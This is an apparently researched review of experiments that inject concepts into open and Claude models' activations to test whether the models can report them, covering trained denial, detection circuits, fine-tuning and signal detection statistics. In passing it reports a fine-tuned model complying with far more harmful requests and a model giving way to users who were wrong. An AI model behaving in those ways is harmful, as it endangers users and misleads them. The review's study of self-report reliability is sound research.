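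This is better evidence for trained denial than the refusal experiment, since it changes denial more directly. The preferred answers trained models to claim inner states regardless of what was happening inside them. If the models had learned only that, they would also have reported injected thoughts when there were none.

Results from Anthropic's models are less consistent. Lindsey tested "helpful-only" variants, which share base models with the public Claude models but were post-trained differently, to minimise refusals. The variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected injections significantly more often than they reported false ones. Others, unlike the public models, had many false positives.

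When the helpful-only variant of Opus 4 invented a thought, its most common choices were "apple" and "elephant". Qwen3 235B and Sonnet 4.5 favoured the same words in other tests, so several models seem to fall back on these words when they have to name a thought they have no information about.

Each variant shares a base model with a public version, so differences between the two must come from post-training. But Anthropic's training for these variants put less emphasis on both honesty and harmlessness. The false positives could have appeared because the variants refused less, or because they had less training against making things up. Lindsey's comparison can't separate these explanations. This matters for open models too, because removing a model's denials is useful only if the model remains honest about empty trials.

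### How Gemma gets from "no" to "yes"

Macar and colleagues also traced how an injection changes the answer inside Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, which break a layer's computation into many separate features, each responding to a particular kind of content. Google DeepMind has released transcoders for Gemma, and few other open models have them.

The researchers injected a concept at layer 37 of 62 and looked at the features just before the model began its answer. They ranked the features by how strongly each pushed the model towards "No" rather than "Yes", and called the top 200 "gates". Many of these also respond to ordinary text in which somebody gives a negative answer. A typical gate is most active when nothing has been injected, and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. The same happens when the injected vector points in the opposite direction, which would explain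 why opposite vectors can both trigger detection.

Most gates are in layers 45 to 61. Hundreds of thousands of other features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, lie between the injection and the gates. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they reduce the gates' activity. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite or astronomy when it is constellations. Others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal writing. Each seems to contribute a little evidence that something is out of place.

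To test this account, the researchers reset features to the level they would have had without an injection. This switches off an evidence carrier's response and switches a gate back on, because the injection had made the gate less active.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reset the gates during an injection | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Give the gates their injection-trial levels without an injection | The model claims an injection in up to 25.1% of trials |
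| Reset all evidence carriers during an injection | The activity of the main gate roughly doubles |
| Reset the highest-ranked evidence carriers during an injection | Detection falls only modestly |
| Reset the 200 features that most promote "Yes" | No meaningful change in detection |

So Gemma answers "no" by default, and it detects an injection through the removal of that default rather than by building up a "yes". Removing the default is partly sufficient for a "yes", because the model then claims injected thoughts that aren't there (25.1% in the second row). The evidence carriers matter collectively, but no small group of them is essential.

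Naming the concept depends much less on the gates. The researchers started some replies with a claim of detection, so that the model only had to name the concept. It did so correctly 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% after they reset the gates. A model can therefore say "no" while information about the concept remains available by another route. This may be what happened when Opus 4.1 denied an injected thought and then wrote about the ocean.

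The gates show how post-training can both help and hinder the same model. In the base version of Gemma, the main gate responds much less to injections, so post-training seems to have largely built the mechanism rather than uncovered one that was already there. Post-training also gave the model a default "no", which changes to "yes" only when something has reduced the gates' activity. The base model lacks this default and says "yes" in about four trials out of ten, with or without an injection.

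The default "no" is separate from the tendency to refuse, however. When Macar and colleagues weakened that tendency, the model detected far more injections, although the gates worked much as before. Refusal training must therefore suppress reports by some means other than the gates, and the researchers found signs that weakening the tendency to refuse let the model use different evidence. In this model, post-training makes accurate reports possible, but the refusal training it includes also makes them rarer.

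Neither effect explains why Gemma detects some concepts and not others. Of the 500 concepts in the main experiment, it detected 55 in at least 90% of trials and never detected 63. For example, it detected garlic in every trial but never detected silk. A general reluctance to claim thoughts should apply to both. Injecting a concept that the model misses tends to reduce the gates' activity less than injecting one it detects. The model may therefore miss some concepts because the injection produces too little evidence, which is closer to the capability explanation.

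The mechanism might also be less specialised than it looks. If many gates are ordinary features for saying "no", an injection that makes them less active could also weaken correct negative answers to unrelated questions. Macar and colleagues have other evidence against a general push towards "yes", including the opposite-direction test. But if any unusual activity can override the default "no", the model may be detecting that something is odd rather than observing a thought. The researchers traced the circuit mainly in one model and could not establish attention's role in it.

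### Denials of feeling

Most examples of trained denial concern feelings, not injected words. *The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”*, a community article from April 2026 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, observes that most deployed models answer questions about feelings with the same formula regardless of context. Such an answer gives no information about the model's state, even if it is true.

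In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), DeTure surveyed such denials in 115 models. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the survey covered 4,595 conversations with models from more than 25 providers. In each conversation, DeTure asked the model about its preferences, let it choose a creative task, and ended with structured questions about its experience. DeTure argues that a model that has learned to misdescribe its own states in one respect can't be trusted to describe them accurately in others.

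A survey can show that denial is common, but to show that the denials are false, researchers would need to know what state the model was in. DeTure takes it as established that models have real access to their own states, partly because of Lindsey's work and Ji-An and colleagues' experiments on predicting activations. Singh and colleagues showed that a model could do well in the activation experiments by judging the text. Shiller's review for Eleos AI also looked at how accurate answers relate to denials of mental states. It used injections, which at least give researchers a known state to compare the answers with.

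*Who Put the I in AI?* raises a similar objection to an experiment that steered a model between affirming and denying consciousness. The researchers made the steering vector by comparing the model's activations during the two kinds of answer. Adding the vector changed what the model said about itself, but this shows only that the model's answers depend on a tendency to give them, not that they depend on any state they describe. The essay also discusses work on Olmo checkpoints, which found that post-training installs a persona and that a separate gate suppresses first-person claims. That gate concerns claims about experience, so it may not be the same as the gates in Gemma.

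*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) avoids this problem by injecting a pain state and checking whether models report it. The injection changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could read the state from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. After training, the model could name the state without error. But apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did. Asking while the state was present didn't increase reports either. The model may have learned to deny pain, as assistants usually do, or it may never have been trained to report such a state. The experiment doesn't favour either explanation.

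*Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)* (Kalfus, 2026), a small experiment from November 2026, manipulates denial by trying to convince a model that it can't feel emotion. It then injects an emotion and asks whether the model felt anything. The experiment tests Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3 32B. Its name refers to Kimi and to Mary's room, a philosophical thought experiment about knowledge and experience.

Kalfus gave both models a 975-word argument that language models can't feel emotions. Each model replied that it agreed, and Kalfus kept that reply in the conversation. Kalfus also trained the denial into Qwen by collecting 1,200 answers it gave with the argument in its context, then training it to give the same answers without the argument. Another copy of Qwen was trained the same way with an argument that it can't count letters, to control for the effects of training a model to hold any negative belief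 about itself.

Next, the model received an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works, followed by a prewritten answer. Kalfus injected an emotion vector, a control vector or nothing while the model processed that answer, and asked about emotion only afterwards, when the vector was no longer active, as in Vogel's tests. Kalfus suggests that the experiment may show internal effects of emotional introspection, but does not present it as evidence for or against consciousness.

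The most useful comparison is between the two trained copies of Qwen, one that learned to deny emotion and one that learned it couldn't count letters. If the first reported an injected emotion less often than the second, while activations showed the emotion equally strongly in both, then training a denial would be enough to suppress a report. But both copies started from an assistant that was already post-trained, so both inherited any denial Qwen's developers had taught it. If the two copies did equally badly, that original denial might already have been strong enough to suppress the reports of both.

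## What does it show if a small model can be trained to report its internal states?

Open models that miss almost every injected concept can learn to report nearly all of them with a few hours of training. The training may have only brought out an ability the models already had, which would count heavily against the capability explanation. Or it may have created a new detector for one kind of disturbance, in which case the untrained models could have lacked the ability. Singh and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models from their experiments because of this second possibility.

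### Three trained models

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect and name injected concepts. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For Qwen2.5 32B, the corrections contain about 270 million adjustable numbers, equal to 0.8% of the model's parameters. Each model was trained on 6,828 examples four times, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. In most examples, one of 500 concepts was injected about two-thirds of the way through the layers, only at the last position of the prompt. The rest had a random vector or nothing injected, and the correct answer for these was that there was no injected thought.

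Rivera and Africa then tested the models on 121 new concepts. Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of them. None of the seven models reported an injection on the empty trials, although Gemma 2 9B had a false positive rate of 5% in a separate test at the same layer and position. The training had side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%.

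Hahami and colleagues propose "introspection fine-tuning", which trains a model to identify which of ten sentences contains an injection. They also used LoRA, with at most 3,000 examples. As in their earlier location test, the answer begins with a scripted claim to have detected a thought. On 50 new concepts, the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 9.6%, no better than guessing, to 60.6%.

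The smallest change was in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where Macar and colleagues added a single vector to the output of one layer in Gemma 3 27B and left the original weights unchanged. They trained the vector's 5,376 numbers on 8,000 examples, half of them with an injection. On 100 new concepts, the model detected injections 74.7 percentage points more often and both detected and named the concept 54.7 points more often, still without false positives.

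| Model | Study | Numbers adjusted | Test on new concepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Rivera and Africa | about 270 million | Detect an injection | 7.9% before, 95.5% after |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hahami and colleagues | about 11 million | Find one of ten sentences | 9.6% before, 60.6% after |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 5,376 | Detect an injection | up 74.7 points |

Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, got even higher scores from Gemma 3 27B with LoRA. Their model detected every injection of 50 new nouns, had no false positives, and named 84.6% of the nouns after further training on naming. They injected the nouns at a strength of only 1, and only while the model read the prompt. Detection stopped improving before the model had seen all its training examples once.

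### Does a small change mean a latent ability?

Hahami and colleagues conclude that so little training can't have created a new ability. They write that models with a billion parameters already have what they need for introspection and lack only "the right training signal to express it".

But detecting an injection may simply be easy to learn. Rivera and Africa give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that ordinary activations $h$ vary around an average $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The best way to detect a known vector $v$ is then to check whether

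$$s = v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

exceeds a threshold. This is only a weighted sum of the activations minus a constant, and a network can compute it in a single step. Naming the concept takes one such sum for each candidate. A model could therefore learn both tasks without any general ability to observe itself.

Rubin and colleagues' probes support this. In a model that had barely begun pre-training, a probe learned to find the altered sentence almost every time from only 288 labelled trials, about a tenth as many as Hahami and colleagues used. Even in networks with random weights, and with no question in the prompt, probes identified the most strongly altered sentences 21.5% of the time from activations 256 tokens later, against 11.1% for guessing. Nobody would credit a random network with introspection, so when a model quickly learns to locate injections, this shows mainly that they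 leave an obvious trace.

Training a small adapter can also teach a model a shortcut. Thompson and colleagues found that their smallest adapters made the model very accurate at detecting injections, but generally also made it more likely to answer "yes" wrongly to unrelated questions during an injection. The largest adapter had this effect least. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether the model already had the ability, because making it say "yes" more often may take fewer parameters than teaching it to report injections specifically.

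The single vector added to Gemma is better evidence of a latent ability. It is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether a concept was injected or which one, and the model's original weights must supply that information. The vector pushes the model towards "yes" in some middle layers, so it may work mainly by weakening the default "no". The text hardly changes between trials without an injection, so the model's score for "yes" on those trials probably hardly changes either. Training could then lower the threshold to just above that score, which would allow many correct reports without any false ones.

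The results from Thompson and colleagues are harder to explain as training lowering the model's threshold for saying "yes". Before training, when told to answer briefly, the same Gemma model said "yes" in 37.2% of trials with an injection and 75.4% of trials without one. A change in its willingness to say "yes" could not turn that into a perfect score. The prompts may have confused the untrained model, since some asked for arbitrary code words such as "east" and "west" instead of "yes" and "no". If confusion doesn't explain the result, training must have improved how well the model told the two kinds of trial apart at this low injection strength.

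### Transfer to other internal states

If training brought out a general ability to introspect, it should also improve reports about states it did not cover. Most tests of this found little or no improvement.

| Training | New task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate an injection and name it (Llama 3.2 1B) | Pick the stronger of two injections | 30.2% | 52.2% |
| Detect an injection (Gemma 3 27B with LoRA) | Name the concept | 0% | 2.6% |
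| Detect and name (Gemma 3 27B with one vector) | Recognise a reply that somebody else wrote for it | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Detect and name (Gemma 3 27B with one vector) | Mention a hint that changed its answer | 37.5% | 21.5% |

Hahami and colleagues present the first row as successful transfer. The model's average accuracy was only 50%, the same as guessing, but at the best combination of layer and strength it rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the model did learn something that applies to both tasks. In both, it has to pick the sentence with the more disturbed activations, so a single detector of disturbance could handle them.

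Training did not make Thompson and colleagues' Gemma models better at following an instruction to think about a word while copying a sentence. The trained models also failed when asked about an injected concept without naming it. In six examples, the model trained only on detection said every concept was living, including "concrete" and "spears". These examples are too few to measure a rate, but they give no sign that the model could reason about a thought it had detected.

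The last two rows show that the single vector made other kinds of self-report worse. Macar and colleagues attribute this to shorter, more assertive answers. The model became more likely to claim any reply as its own, and it left out reasoning steps where it might have mentioned a hint.

Transfer also depends on which vectors the model has to detect. Rivera and Africa made concept vectors by ten other methods and scaled them to the same length. Their trained Gemma 2 9B detected most of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors and almost none of the others. They conclude that the model had learned to recognise certain directions rather than to detect anomalies in general. Training probably encouraged this, because an eighth of the examples taught the model to answer "no" to random vectors.

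The evidence is more encouraging for models' reports about how they make decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) extended the experiment in which GPT-4o learned invented people's preferences, and found that training models to explain those preferences also improved their explanations of choices they had not been fine-tuned to make. The models could still have been drawing on stored knowledge about their own habits. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to describe behaviours they have learned, leaves open whether its method produces introspection in the strict sense.

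Poor transfer is evidence against a general faculty of introspection, but it doesn't show whether training created the narrow skill or brought out one the model already had, since an existing skill could be just as narrow. Lindsey's results suggest that even Claude uses separate mechanisms for noticing an injection and for judging whether it meant to say a word.

### Old circuits or new ones?

Comparing the circuits before and after training is a more direct way to tell whether training strengthens existing mechanisms or creates new ones. With the added vector, Gemma still detected injections best at roughly the same layers, which Macar and colleagues interpret as evidence that the vector amplifies existing components. But the main gate, which normally promotes "no", became less active, and features in the last few layers contributed more to the answer. The trained model therefore seems to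 use much of the same internal evidence as before, but to partly bypass the mechanism that originally turned it into an answer.

Rivera and Africa traced how injecting a concept changes the activations in Gemma 2 9B. The changes for different concepts start out in different directions and gradually turn towards a shared one. Their cosine similarity to this shared direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer. A simple linear formula predicts the final change from the injected vector almost as well in the untrained model (0.79) as in the trained one (0.83). But inserting the change predicted for the untrained model into the trained one did not trigger a report.

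They conclude that training redirected an existing process. This is true in that the untrained model already carried the disturbance forward in a predictable way, but many networks would, because small changes to their activations often have roughly proportional effects later on. The part that turned the disturbance into a report appears to be new. This fits the explanation that the model lacked training better than the explanation that refusals were hiding an existing skill.

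*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the original model may not have made the information available at all. The researchers trained models to report a simpler state, such as how active a single neuron was when the model read a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B's reports closely matched the neuron's natural activity. But when they overwrote that activity, the reports often failed to follow, especially for neurons in later layers. The model had learned to estimate the value from other cues.

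Including overwritten values in the training fixed much of this problem. The skill carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers missing from the training. In another test of ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers switched the adapter off while the model read the text and on for the question. The reports then followed overwritten values no better than chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that models can't introspect on some of their natural signals until training changes how they process the text. This may not apply to injected concepts, because a single neuron's activity is much more obscure than the concept "bread".

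Comparing a model's attention heads before and after introspection fine-tuning would show whether the training strengthens the ones that Zou and colleagues traced or creates a different mechanism. Hahami and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Do larger models learn it more easily?

If the ability were latent and grew with general capability, larger models should need less training to show it. Rivera and Africa's results partly fit this. After the same training, detection rose with model size, from 85.5% in Qwen2.5 7B to 95.5% in the 32B version, and from 43.3% in Llama 3 8B to 86.9% in the 70B version. But Gemma 2 9B reached 90.8%, higher than the 70B Llama, although it had detected nothing before training. These scores also measure final performance, not learning speed. Even a clear difference in speed would be weak evidence, because larger models learn many new tasks from fewer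 examples.

Introspection fine-tuning showed the opposite trend, with smaller models improving more. Average accuracy rose by 51 points in the 1B Llama model, 20 in the 3B model and 12 in the 8B model. The training set-up may explain this, because Hahami and colleagues injected concepts only in layers 0 to 15 during training but tested each model on injections throughout its depth. Training therefore covered all 16 layers of the smallest model but only half of the 32 layers in the largest.

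Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a sharper effect of size and a way to overcome it. They repeated Plunkett's experiment on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but trained them only to make the choices, not to describe the preferences. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the 32B model began to describe the preferences behind its choices accurately. In a longer run with that model, the correlation between its descriptions and its choices rose from about 0.25 at an early checkpoint to 0.83 at a later one, while its choices improved only moderately.

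During training, the learned preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspected that this let the model's existing mechanisms for describing things access them. They therefore retrained the 14B model, which had failed to describe its preferences, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its descriptions became markedly more accurate, although it still had no training in self-report. Much of the problem was therefore where training had stored the information, although the first experiment alone would have suggested that the model was too small for the task.

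## How could an experiment separate lack of capability from failure caused by training?

Comparing small models with large ones can't by itself establish that the small ones lack the ability, as Atkinson and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model shows. An experiment has to vary size and training independently, and measure a model's sensitivity to injections separately from its reluctance to say "yes".

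### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "prompted report" means an answer given after extra text or a gentler question, and "light training" means training a small adapter on a few thousand examples.

| Explanation | Internal signal | Plain report | Prompted report | Report after light training | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Missing in weak models, or in a form their later layers can't use | No better than guessing | Still no better than guessing | Improves slowly, and only for the kind of injection in the training | Improves with size when post-training is the same |
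| Trained denial | Present and usable | Nearly always "no", but less firmly after an injection | Correct reports rise much more than false ones | Removing the denial is enough | Small, because the result depends on what training taught |
| Missing training | Present, but not connected to the answer | No better than guessing | Helps little, unless the prompt includes worked examples | Improves quickly and carries over to new concepts and states | Small among models with the same training in self-report |
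| No introspection in any model | A trace of disturbance, which odd text also leaves | Can look good, but fails on control questions and altered text | "Yes" rises on the controls too | The model learns to detect the disturbance used in training | Follows general skill at answering questions |

No single column is enough to distinguish the explanations. An internal signal is weak evidence against the capability explanation, because probes find one almost everywhere, even in the untrained networks that Rubin and colleagues tested. Ferrara trained probes that detected alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in two models whose own answers were no more accurate than chance.

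Light training is even harder to interpret, because it can create an ability as well as reveal one. Lindsey asked whether training for introspection would remove the differences between models. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) shows that it can remove at least some of them. After training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could report an injected thought about a volcano, a concept not used in that training. It did only 7.5 percentage points worse on such new concepts than on familiar ones. But equal scores after training don't show that the models were equal before it. Tang and colleagues found that their models' scores after training mostly stayed level or fell as size increased, whereas one would expect them to rise if training had uncovered an ability that grows with size.

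Poor transfer doesn't prove that the model lacked the information. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a model's fine-tuning data, the model became better at telling human-written texts from AI-written ones in newspapers and textbooks, but its answers on chat messages became systematically wrong. These answers followed the output of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts, so the model seems to have learned a rule that worked for news but gave the wrong answers for chats.

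### Sensitivity and reluctance

Besides sensitivity, $d'$, signal detection theory gives a second number for each model. This is the criterion, $c$, which measures its reluctance to say "yes". With $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false positive rate, the two are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

When $c$ is zero, the model misses injections at the same rate as it reports false ones. When $c$ is positive, it misses injections at a higher rate than it reports false ones, and when $c$ is negative, at a lower rate.

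A model's criterion can vary widely between situations. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way when a user disputed its answer. When users appealed to authority, it gave way to 55.5% of those who were right and 5.3% of those who were wrong. When they just persisted, the figures were 82.8% and 21.3%. Sensitivity was 1.72 in both cases, but the criterion $c$ fell from 0.73 to −0.07. The model was more likely to give way to persistence than to appeals to authority, but it distinguished valid objections from invalid ones equally well.

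Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied a similar analysis to 44 open models. They asked each model whether it would be wise to use a particular tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a fixed rule to determine the right answers. Within most model families, sensitivity rose with size, as one would expect of a capability. Reluctance did not track size in the same way, and two releases of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral. The researchers could also change reluctance by adding a vector to a model's activations. Training four models to imitate the answers they gave under this steering made the change permanent and had no significant effect on sensitivity. Training on the correct answers also raised sensitivity.

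These results suggest a way to test self-report. If post-training has only taught a model to deny inner states, undoing that training should lower $c$ without changing $d'$, as the steering did. If the model never learned to use information about its states, teaching it to do so should raise $d'$.

However, a high $c$ alone is not evidence of denial. Dong and colleagues reversed the question in some trials, so that "No" meant the model should act, and found that three Qwen3.5 models and one GLM model had mainly been reluctant to write "Yes". An injection test should therefore also ask whether a trial was ordinary, so that "No" reports an injection. It should include a similarly difficult task unrelated to the model, such as spotting a slightly odd sentence. The results would point to trained denial only if the model were more reluctant to report its own states than to report the odd sentences.

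### Gemma's figures, recalculated

The interpretation of the Gemma 3 27B results in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is difficult to measure. The original assistant produced no false positives, and $z(0)$ is minus infinity, so the table uses three possible values for the true rate. The two assistants received injections at strength 2, and the base model at strengths up to 4.

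| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Hits | False positives | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | −0.07 to −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Original assistant | 10.8% | 3% (assumed) | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Original assistant | 10.8% | 0.5% (assumed) | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Original assistant | 10.8% | 0.1% (assumed) | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Refusal weakened | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

Whether weakening refusal improved Gemma's sensitivity depends on the original assistant's true false positive rate. If that rate was 0.5%, sensitivity rose by about a third, but if it was 0.1%, only the reluctance fell and sensitivity didn't rise. Even zero false positives in 100 empty trials, the number Lindsey ran, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports zero false positives in 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama, so the true rates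 could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

Researchers often correct a count of zero by adding half a trial to it, a method called log-linear correction. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method. The corrected rate for $n$ empty trials is $0.5/(n+1)$. The original Gemma, unchanged, would get a $d'$ of 1.34 if it passed 100 empty trials and 2.05 if it passed 1,000. A similar correction probably explains why Ferrara's specially trained model scored exactly 5.15. It answered correctly on all 100 trials with an alteration and all 100 without one, and 5.15 is about the highest score possible with that many trials.

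The scale matters too. The formula for $d'$ assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve, and at rates below 1% the result depends heavily on the curve's thin tail. An alternative is to compare log odds, which is the scale that applies when software draws a "yes" or "no" from a model's scores:

$$L = \ln\frac{H}{1-H} - \ln\frac{F}{1-F}$$

The version with weakened refusal scores 3.1 on this scale. The original assistant would score the same if its false positive rate were about 0.5%, but its $d'$ would equal the modified version's only if that rate were about 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.5%, weakening refusal would therefore show a real gain in sensitivity when measured by $d'$ but no gain on this scale.

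*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured a false-alarm rate for the same model, Gemma 3 27B. In an injection test that also included pictures, the model reported an injection in three of 972 trials without one, or 0.3%. If that rate applied here, the original assistant would have a $d'$ of about 1.5, which leaves room for a small gain. But the rate depends strongly on the prompt. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects, even though nobody had injected anything. It named associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

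The existing Gemma data could also help check whether weakening refusal only made the model less reluctant. If so, the concepts should rank in roughly the same order by detection rate as they did in the original model. A very different order would suggest that the altered model was using other evidence.

### When a prompt changes more than reluctance

The document about introspection had a different effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These calculations use the average probabilities of "yes" in *Latent Introspection*.

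| Prompt | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Document about introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

If the document had only made the model less reluctant, a false positive rate of 0.8% would have come with a hit rate of about 1.1%. The observed hit rate was 39.9%, so trials with and without an injection became much easier to tell apart. The document may have helped the model use information it already had, or it may only have given the vector more positions to act on. Injecting only at the original positions, with the document placed outside them, would distinguish these explanations.

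The values are only illustrative. They come from averages over nine concepts, not from counts of answers, and rounding alone would allow the first $d'$ to be anywhere from 0 to 0.27. Also, a model that detected four concepts in every trial and never detected the other five would have a similar average to one that detected all nine in 40% of trials.

A prompt can also do harm, as it did with Llama 3.3 70B. With the document, the model's rates correspond to a $d'$ of about −1.3. Laubrock explains, for judgments of authorship, that a bias towards one answer can't push sensitivity below zero. The evidence must therefore have been affecting Llama's answers in the wrong direction.

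### A study that varies size and training

A decisive study would apply the same set of post-training recipes to base models of several sizes. Every recipe would include ordinary preference training, because without it the models might say "yes" indiscriminately.

| Addition to ordinary preference training | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The starting point for each size |
| Answers that deny inner states | Whether learned denial is enough to suppress reports |
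| Answers that affirm inner states | Whether the opposite habit produces correct reports or only more claims |
| Correct reports of injections, and "no" on empty trials | Whether the models had lacked training in self-report |
| The same number of unrelated answers | Whether any extra training would have had the same effect |

With four sizes and three training runs for each combination, the study would need 60 models. Adapters would make that affordable, but they may not be enough, since preference training with an adapter gave the base version of Gemma only a fraction of the ability of Google's own assistant. If every recipe left the models performing near chance, the study couldn't compare the recipes. Olmo is a better starting point because its training is public, and Rubin and colleagues have already tested its 7B and 32B versions. A second model family could supply more sizes.

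The researchers could then fit a simple equation to the sensitivities:

$$d'_{N,r} = a + b\log N + t_r + u_{N,r}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $r$ is the recipe, $b$ is the effect of size, $t_r$ is the effect of the recipe, and $u_{N,r}$ is any effect specific to one combination of size and recipe. Researchers would fit the same equation to $c$. If lack of capability caused the failures, $b$ should be clearly positive for $d'$ under every recipe. If training in denial caused them, the recipe that adds denial should raise $c$ and leave $d'$ unchanged. If a lack of training in self-report caused them, examples of correct reports should raise $d'$ at every size, even for kinds of internal state not in the examples. A large $u_{N,r}$ would mean that the question has no single answer, for instance because self-report training works only above a certain size.

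The injections should disturb every model by the same amount. Rubin and colleagues warn that vectors of equal length don't guarantee this. Ferrara's method, which matches the effect on next-word probabilities, worked well for Qwen2.5 7B, with a measured difference of 0.231 against a target of 0.234.

The researchers should stop the injection before asking the question, and choose the layer for each model using one set of concepts and test it on another. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this for Gemma, which detected and named 38.0% of the concepts used to choose the settings and 33.0% of the new ones. Lindsey reported 20% for Opus 4.1 without this separate test.

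Using several strengths would also show whether detection depends on damage. Ferrara proposes estimating how much more often a model says "yes" as the disturbance of its ordinary output, $\bar D$, shrinks towards zero:

$$m_0 = \lim_{\bar D \to 0^+}\left[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{alteration}, \bar D) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no alteration})\right]$$

If $m_0$ is above zero, the model can detect changes that hardly affect what it would otherwise write, so it can't be relying on its own damaged output.

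**Controls.** Each model should also answer unrelated questions it is equally sure about, to rule out the general shift towards "yes" reported in *Detecting the Disturbance*. Random vectors should disturb the model as much as the concept vectors do. Trials with altered text and no injection, like those Singh and colleagues used, would show whether a model reports only injections or anything unusual. The picture study suggests that this distinction matters for Gemma too.

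It would also help to tell the model different injection rates. A perfectly rational judge told that the rate is 50% instead of 10% should raise its log odds of "yes" by $\ln 9$, about 2.2, on every trial. Varying the stated rate would change the model's reluctance to say "yes" without any training, giving several pairs of hit and false positive rates for the same model. Researchers could then check whether two versions of a model lie on the same curve of hit rate against false positive rate, instead of relying on a single $d'$. Models may not adjust by the right amount, though. When Laubrock told models what share of texts AI had written, base models adjusted too little and most post-trained models too much.

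On every trial, the researchers would record both the model's answer and the answer a probe reads from its activations. They would also need to test whether the model can use the information the probe finds. Laubrock tested this for other judgments by copying activations from one training stage's checkpoint into another's, and by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another.

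An experiment could take a model that was trained to deny inner states and never reports injections, and join its lower layers to the upper layers of a version without that training. If the combined model reports injections correctly, the lower layers must have contained usable information, and the denial arose in the original model's upper layers. If it fails, the result is less informative, because the two halves might be incompatible. Joining two versions that both report injections would show whether incompatibility was the problem.

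Ferrara calculated that 32 test questions per condition would give a 95% confidence interval for $d'$ about 1.2 wide. That is far too wide to separate 1.34 from 1.85. For a model like the original Gemma, with a false positive rate near 0.5%, about 1,000 trials with an injection and 3,000 without one would reduce the uncertainty to about ±0.2.

The empty trials need different wordings. Otherwise the researchers would be measuring a single prompt 3,000 times and would miss cases like "Trial 30", which made Gemma report apples. With an open model, they can also read the probability of "yes" directly, which makes very low rates much easier to measure. Ferrara's published software already includes the alterations, several of the controls and the scoring, but not the questions.

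### A test on newer open models

A simpler test of the capability explanation is to run Lindsey's test on open models that have already overtaken Opus 4.1 in general ability. If general ability determines performance on the test, these models should match Opus 4.1's results.

Some open models almost certainly score higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks, because they score higher than its successor, Opus 4.5. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* gives version 4.0 scores of 49 for Opus 4.5 and 42 for GLM-4.7, then the best open model. At the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. These scores are comparable only if the index did not change between the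 two reports. In June, version 4.1 of the index gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 and Kimi K2.6 43 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so comparing those scores with Opus 4.5's version 4.0 score would wrongly put both models behind it.

Nobody seems to have published results from Lindsey's test on any of the three models. The closest is a preliminary experiment in which Kalfus argues that Kimi K2.6 can't have emotions, then injects them. Cost is one obstacle, since each model has at least a trillion parameters.

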